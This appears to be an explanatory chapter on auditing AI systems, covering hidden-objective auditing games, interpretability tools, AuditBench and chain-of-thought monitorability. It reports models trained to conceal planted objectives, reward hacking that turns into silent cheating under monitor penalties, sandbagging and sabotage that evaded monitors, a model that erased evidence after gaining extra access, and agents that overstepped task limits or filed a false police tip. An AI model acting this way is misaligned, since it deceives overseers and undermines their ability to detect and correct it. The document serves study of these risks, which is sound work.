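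When one model ranked photographs of faces for the word "person", the excess for Asian women was 18.7 percentage points. The researchers could check 15 such associations on a second set of photographs, and 14 went in the same direction.

The captions need not be perfect. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a share α of the images that contain it and wrongly in a share β of the others, then on average:

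measured excess = (α − β) × true excess

Suppose it mentions smiles in 80% of smiling photographs (α = 0.8) and 10% of the rest (β = 0.1). A true excess of 20 points is then measured as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points. But if it never mentions a blurred background, α and β are both 0 for that feature, and the measured excess is 0 however strongly the model relies on the blur.

Every search has some version of this limit, because it can find only what its method can represent. Adebayo and colleagues tried a technique that cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A systematic search can therefore help an auditor find more faults, but she still won't know which ones it missed.

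### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model could replace it.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, for many problems in which the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or income. Such data often allow many different models with similar accuracy, and she expects some of them to be simple. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes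 decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

The pneumonia data support her. The readable model from 2015 scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 scored by random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. But readable models only make faults easier to see, and people can still miss them. In a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, people struggled to find the mistakes of a simple house-price model even when they could see its weights. Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting which patients will return to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

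The main objection to extending Rudin's argument to general-purpose language models is that these models have no readable substitute. Their input is text rather than a fixed list of meaningful facts, and people use the same model to write code, summarise contracts and operate other software. Rudin's proposed rule would not forbid language models for these tasks, because it applies only where an equally good readable model exists.

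Her argument still matters when a company wants a language model to make a narrow decision. A bank could decide on loans with a scorecard and use the language model only to extract facts from the applicant's documents. An auditor could then check those facts against the documents. But a scorecard cannot migrate a database or repair a website, so for agents that do such tasks, an auditor has to look for faults in the language model itself.

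## Finding hidden objectives and unexpected behaviour in language models

An auditor can look for faults in a language model by talking to it, reading its training data or examining its activations. To measure how well these methods work, researchers plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it, much as they did with the dog-breed classifiers. Because a language model can answer questions about itself, they usually also train it to conceal the fault.

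### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a secret objective and other teams try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises the game.

The objective involved reward models. A reward model is an AI system that scores another model's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. If it gives high scores for something irrelevant, the model in training can learn to exploit the error. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, including high scores for any recipe that contains chocolate. They then planted the objective through three kinds of training:

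- They trained the model on documents which claimed that reward models really make these 52 errors.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of them.
- They trained it never to admit why it did so.

The finished model also exploited the other five errors without being trained to. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was seeking high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

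Four teams investigated the model with different levels of access to it. Three received a sample of its training data, and one received none. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain its cause and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

### Tools that read a model's activations

Activations are long lists of numbers, so an auditor needs a way to turn them into something she can read.

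A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

activation ≈ *a*₁ × feature 1 + *a*₂ × feature 2 + …

The dictionary has thousands of entries, called features, but for any one word nearly all the multipliers *a* are zero. Training does not name the features, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "cooking". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well on some data may fail on other data.

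An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor chooses a passage and might ask whether the other model is keeping something secret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that needs neither labels nor questions. One model describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training brings the rebuilt activation *ĥ* closer to the original *h*. To measure success, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

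score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. A score of 0 means the result is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score does not mean that the description is true, because a false statement is not penalised if the second model still rebuilds the same activation (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, 2026). When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to a couplet about a man and a carrot, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the text did not contain. They found that such details are often wrong even when the general theme is right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions for neighbouring words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*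 (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that, with longer training, the score kept rising while the descriptions became less useful on two tests.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of describing them, so researchers can test how different activations would affect the output. They record the model's activations on contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and add the difference to its activations as it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check their tool's description of an activation recorded as a model wrote a couplet. The description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited it to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

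### What the four teams found

Three of the four teams in the Anthropic game found the objective. The fastest team identified the documents about reward models after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features of a sparse autoencoder until it found one linked to errors in reward models.

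Anthropic at first took this to mean that the tool had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. But the researchers later searched the training data directly for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, and found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so no one needed to look inside the model to find them.

The tool worked better from a more ordinary starting point. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text, she only finds more recipes. When the researchers looked at the features that were active as the model wrote the recipe, they found some about reward models as well as cooking. They switched these features on and off and confirmed that they made the model add chocolate.

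Access to the training data was crucial, and the one team without it was the only team that failed. Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a real model.

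Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reading activations could help automated auditors investigate the same kind of model without the data that had planted its objective. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. Even with the autoencoder, they failed in at least 85% of attempts.

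How well a method works can also depend on small differences in how the developer trained the model. Two methods from the original study made the model speak as someone other than the assistant. Having it write the user's messages revealed something about the reward models in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in a Llama model and trained it to resist questioning. Both methods failed almost completely on this model. One sparse autoencoder feature was active whenever the model exploited an error, but in the original Llama model this feature mainly responded to technical text, such as chemistry terms. An auditor who trusted a label like "chemistry" could easily have overlooked it, though the researchers did not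 run an auditing game to test this.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model and four teams are too few to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* and had an AI agent audit them. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

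The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess. The milder training gave models examples of evasive answers to imitate, and the tougher training also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

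The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target and tool.

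The best extra tools were black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. One gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another makes it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. The target may then output information that it has learned to withhold when responding as an assistant. All three helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts and ran them for the agent.

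| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

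These rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where an auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which of them was true. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a normal model.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from the model's middle layers into the words they would predict. On average, these tools helped only with the easiest group of targets.

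| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Tougher | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Tougher | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Some successes don't show in the averages. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the black-box tools with generated prompts reached 15 of 16.

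Those black-box tools are also limited, because how well they work depends on how the model was trained. Having a model continue raw text works well if it learned its behaviour from documents, because it may simply reproduce something like them. On these models, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs, whichever concealment training they had received. On models that had learned from demonstrations and undergone the tougher concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

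### Evidence that the agent did not use

Before running the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

The agent often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did. When it could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. This explains why the generated prompts made such a difference.

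A tool can also distract the agent from a strategy that was already working. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. The summaries did help it detect a tendency to agree with users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and many directed their questions at topics from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

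An agent can have a good clue and still fail to identify the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Another model grew much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

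Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a better investigator might narrow the gap. Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to follow up on the clues.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave internal tools to much stronger agents and tested them on behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out anything unexpected. It then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

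In one conversation, the user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, with answers such as 2 to 9. When the investigator changed only the names "max" and "min", to "a" and "b", the error appeared in just 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

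Some of the behaviours CHIVE found would matter more to an auditor. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Auditing a model this way looks practical, since an investigation at the evaluation standard cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model. But the system follows up only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it could miss a serious fault that is much rarer.

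Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, which are all internal tools. A predictor, itself a language model, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could consult one of the tools up to five times. True cases were edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false cases were edits that changed it by no more than 15. The table shows the results for 1,294 cases from Gemma. As with the pneumonia models, each score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

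| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini's performance. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the settings made no difference, nor did having another AI model spend a night trying to improve the prompts. A weak investigator therefore probably doesn't fully explain the disappointing results in AuditBench.

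The tools changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better, but rarely revealed what had caused the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output identified the cause in only three of 479 cases where the edit mattered. More often it included the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them, and the predictor could already see both in the conversation.

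Sometimes the output was misleading. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

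Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar pattern in tests with Qwen3-8B, where their changes to natural-language autoencoders improved most results but not the ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

An important limit of the experiment is that the tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or steer the model would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Real auditors can intervene, as Anthropic's researchers did when they switched off the features behind the chocolate. Another limit is that no one knows how high a perfect activation-reading tool could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

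The task was also artificial, because anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly instead of predicting its effect. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such test is possible, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think their result still counts against the tools in such cases, because an auditor has less reason to trust a tool about causes she can't check if it cannot identify the ones she can.

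They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models did this quite well, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign that the models used information about themselves that an outside model would lack.

### Are planted objectives fair stand-ins?

Internal tools did much better in the Anthropic game than in CHIVE, perhaps partly because the behaviour in the game was planted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something out of place. If features about reward models are active while a model writes a recipe, an auditor can see at once that something is odd. The causes in CHIVE were part of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so an auditor would expect to see them in the activations.

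Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easy it is to find. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation was about the military. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easy it was to find would then come mainly from the planting method.

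An automated investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk in the original models in 41.1% of attempts on average. The researchers also trained new models on the original models' answers, which passed on the quirk. For these new models, the rate was only 16.3%. This may be because the original training texts were written in an unnatural style, which left traces in the original models but not in those trained on their ordinary answers.

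To imitate how a quirk might arise in a real product, the researchers also altered part of the developer's data for one stage of the model's normal training, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The activation oracle then succeeded in only 10.8% of attempts on average. Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the quirk, which an auditor of a leading commercial model may not have.

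These models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights each, and a liking for Italian food is very different from deception. The study therefore cannot show how hard it would be to find a natural objective in a large model. It does show that an auditor can infer little from the success rate on one kind of planted model about another kind, let alone about a natural fault.

Planted objectives can be harder to find than natural ones. The models in AuditBench were trained to resist questioning, whereas a model may make no attempt to hide a natural fault, so an auditor could find it more easily by talking to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models with many kinds of planted objectives, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

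### Problems found in real audits

The best evidence for internal tools comes from faults that nobody planted and that researchers could confirm in another way. Anthropic found one while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural-language autoencoder to one such case, and its descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

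The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne", so the mention of vodka does not seem to explain the Russian. The researchers eventually used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An auditor could check that finding without trusting the tool.

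The researchers may not have needed the tool. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to two older Claude models and asked each for its five most likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. An auditor would still have had to check those guesses, but could have started with the training data and skipped the activations. This shortcut works only when the behaviour is already visible, so it would not help with an objective that has not yet affected anything the auditor has seen.

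A natural-language autoencoder can also help reveal a model's motives. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. If that description is right, the model was deliberately hiding what it had done rather than doing routine clean-up. A log of the model's actions could have shown both steps, but not necessarily why it removed the evidence.

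During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the same kind of tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work. Neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading, so an auditor who read only the text would have had no reason to suspect this.

Anthropic has also used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested. It found them in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and less than 1% for real conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that rewriting the test material to be more realistic also reduced the signs of suspicion. This pattern is what one would expect if the tool were detecting something real, but nobody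 can check whether a particular description is correct.

All these examples come from Anthropic, which developed both the models and the tool. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other means before relying on them. They could confirm the explanation for the language switching by finding the faulty data, but no comparable record exists to confirm a suspicion that the model never stated.

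## Written reasoning as a record of an agent's decisions

An auditor can read a model's written reasoning but cannot easily confirm a suspicion the model never put into words. An agent's chain of thought often names its next subgoal and the alternatives it considered, and it is the closest readable record of how the agent chooses. Developers already rely on it to supervise agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company monitors full transcripts of internal runs, including the chain of thought, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

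### Why agents write out their plans

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. If a problem needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next tokens. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo compare this with how people solve complex problems in steps.

Suppose an agent moving customer data to a full server writes, "I could ask the storage team or delete the old backups, but asking would take a day." That sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its next action, unlike an explanation written after the action.

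But a model only needs to write out its reasoning when it cannot reach a decision without doing so. Deleting a file to free up space is an easy decision, so a capable model may make it without writing any reasoning. When the model does write its reasoning, it may omit the real reason or give a false one, because training that rewards only the final result does not penalise this.

The chain of thought is therefore likely to be most informative about long, difficult plans, because an agent could hardly organise a break-in lasting several days without writing down much of the plan. It could still delete the wrong folder in one unexplained step.

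### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of a system's reasoning and actions can predict or detect a given kind of behaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Suppose the agent writes "The backups are taking up space, so I'll delete them", but does not mention that a note on the server recommended deleting them. It has left out a cause of its decision, as models often did in the hint experiments. A monitor (usually a second language model) can still read the sentence and stop the deletion.

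Reasoning can also be faithful but hard to monitor. An agent might accurately record everything that influenced it, but in thousands of lines of shorthand that nobody else can follow.

Monitorability depends on the behaviour and on the monitor. The same text may reveal that a model plans to delete files but not that it is flattering the user, and a strong monitor may notice something that a weak one misses. A developer who calls a model "monitorable" should therefore specify which behaviour and which monitor they mean.

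### How researchers measure monitorability

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The evaluations have three designs, illustrated here with the data migration.

| Design | What the monitor must work out | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt affected the behaviour | Did a note recommending deletion make the agent delete the backups? |
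| Process | How the model reached its result | Did the agent compress files to make room, or delete them? |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has a certain feature | Did the agent destroy the only copy of anything? |

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor can't score well by flagging everything, because its score is the share of harmful runs it flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of harmful runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

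OpenAI found that monitors could do far better when they saw a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons more briefly. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the smaller model is then easier to monitor but needs more computing power.

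When Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data in April, they added a filter to make the estimates from intervention tests less sensitive to chance changes in behaviour.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published early work on monitorability in January 2026. METR gave agents a hidden side task alongside their main task, then tested whether monitors noticed the side task and whether the agents could evade the monitors. This setup is closer than a planted hint to what an auditor fears, because the agent has something to conceal.

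In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They checked that the ratings responded when they deliberately degraded the text, then found that several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. But a clear and complete argument for an answer would score well even if the model had reached the answer in another way. Emmons and colleagues present their ratings as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

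A less direct approach is to measure how well a model can alter its reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models do this poorly and presented the limitation as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning would find it hard to disguise. Researchers told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Success rates were much higher, at 38% to 69%, when the instructions applied to the final answer.

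### Penalising suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program stop before the tests could fail. A monitor given the model's chain of thought detected 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. To discourage cheating, the researchers tried penalizing the model during training when a monitor caught it planning to cheat.

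The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. At first this reduced the cheating somewhat. With more training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about it, and the monitor missed most cases.

A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, suspicious reasoning loses 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

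| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 |

Training favours whatever earns the most. The penalty makes open cheating worse than honesty, but silent cheating still beats both.

OpenAI therefore hides the chain of thought from graders, the programs and models that assign rewards. This removes the direct incentive for models to clean up their reasoning, but other parts of training can still change it. In the March study, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with checkable answers cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase that control. The effect evidently depends on the model or the details of its training, so a developer cannot assume that hiding the reasoning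 from graders will keep it readable.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

In its technical documentation for Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

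Astra also has much more control over its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports the results for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, on a set of more than 13,000 tasks:

| Model | Instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The reassuring result from March therefore did not last long. In some tests, Astra also wrote much less when it knew someone was monitoring its reasoning, and some successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no written reasoning. An auditor of those attacks could have learned nothing from the chain of thought about how the model chose its subgoals.

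OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

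The drop in flags is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that Astra misbehaves less. The monitor may be missing more misbehaviour, and the fall in monitorability makes that explanation more plausible. Still, Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI has other evidence of this, including tests of whether it respects security limits.

The evasion tests also explain only part of the decline in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability decreased in its standard evaluations, and Financial Express reports that it fell further when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* also says that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely no longer do what developers now expect of it.

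### Why the decline may continue

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in OpenAI's models. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

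OpenAI measures how well a model predicts the next token by its perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports some of the company's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, including about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could use a chain of thought productively, and about 0.76 for a recent model that solved long-standing mathematical problems. These figures do not measure the reasoning text, but together with Wang and colleagues' finding, they suggest that the progress in prediction that first made written reasoning useful is now making some of it unnecessary.

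Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both indirect measures are imperfect. A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its text may have no reason to disguise anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The prediction that models will become harder to monitor is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

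### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

Even a detailed chain of thought can mislead a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra examine records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

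This is the opposite of the 2025 result. The reasoning may have contained justifications that persuaded the monitor, or the extra text may have distracted it. AISI itself warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats it. It does suggest that a monitor should judge the agent's actions before reading its reasons.

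Written reasoning can also show whether a model understood its limits, which its actions alone cannot. AISI also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside the limits of its task. Financial Express reports that the model often recognised the limits in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, so it had not simply misunderstood them. Making the limits more explicit substantially reduced the attacks, so the model's understanding of its instructions mattered too.

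A model's written reasoning can also show that it suspects it is being tested. According to Exame, six OpenAI models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one evaluation, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions that OpenAI examined. A model may also have the suspicion without writing it down, as the signs in Claude's activations suggest.

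### The case for a duty to keep reasoning readable

O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They start from the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems. In one case, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. They believe developers should not be allowed to make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinise.

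A law could put this principle into practice by requiring developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. The duty would go further than the AI Act's logging requirement. The case for it depends on four premises:

1. Holding someone accountable for an agent's conduct requires knowing what the agent was trying to do.
2. Readable reasoning often provides this knowledge, and nothing else yet does so as well.
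3. Developers can keep reasoning readable through the way they design and train models.
4. Without a law, some of them will not.

The first premise is true of some kinds of accountability. An investigator trying to prevent another false police tip needs to know whether the agent believed the tip, misread its instructions or invented a story to finish a task. But a court could order a company to pay for the damage regardless of the agent's reasons, as it often can with defective products. The duty would therefore do more to prevent harm and assign blame than to compensate victims.

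The second premise has reasonable support. Tools that read activations are still unreliable, while AISI could see from Astra's reasoning that Astra had recognised limits it then ignored. AISI's other result, in which the reasoning made the monitor worse, is a reason to read the reasoning carefully but not to do without it, because an investigator can ignore misleading reasoning and look at the actions but cannot recover reasoning the model never wrote.

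The third premise is only partly true. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and the rewards, all of which affect the written reasoning. But Wang and colleagues found that better prediction also improves reasoning without a chain of thought, and much of a new model's added capability comes from better prediction. A developer might do everything right and still find its next model harder to monitor. The law would then have to either excuse the decline in monitorability or forbid the model's release.

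The fourth premise is a forecast about competition, and Astra's release is some evidence for it. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, yet it released a model it knew was harder to monitor. It could reply that it had added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at considerable cost, and that the model was safer overall. A competitor less concerned about monitorability would have even less reason to hold a model back.

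### What readability would cost

Readable reasoning takes time and computing power, so longer reasoning would noticeably raise costs for a company that answers millions of requests. A strict duty to produce readable reasoning might also rule out more efficient designs that do most of their computation without text. Developers in countries without the duty could then offer cheaper or better models.

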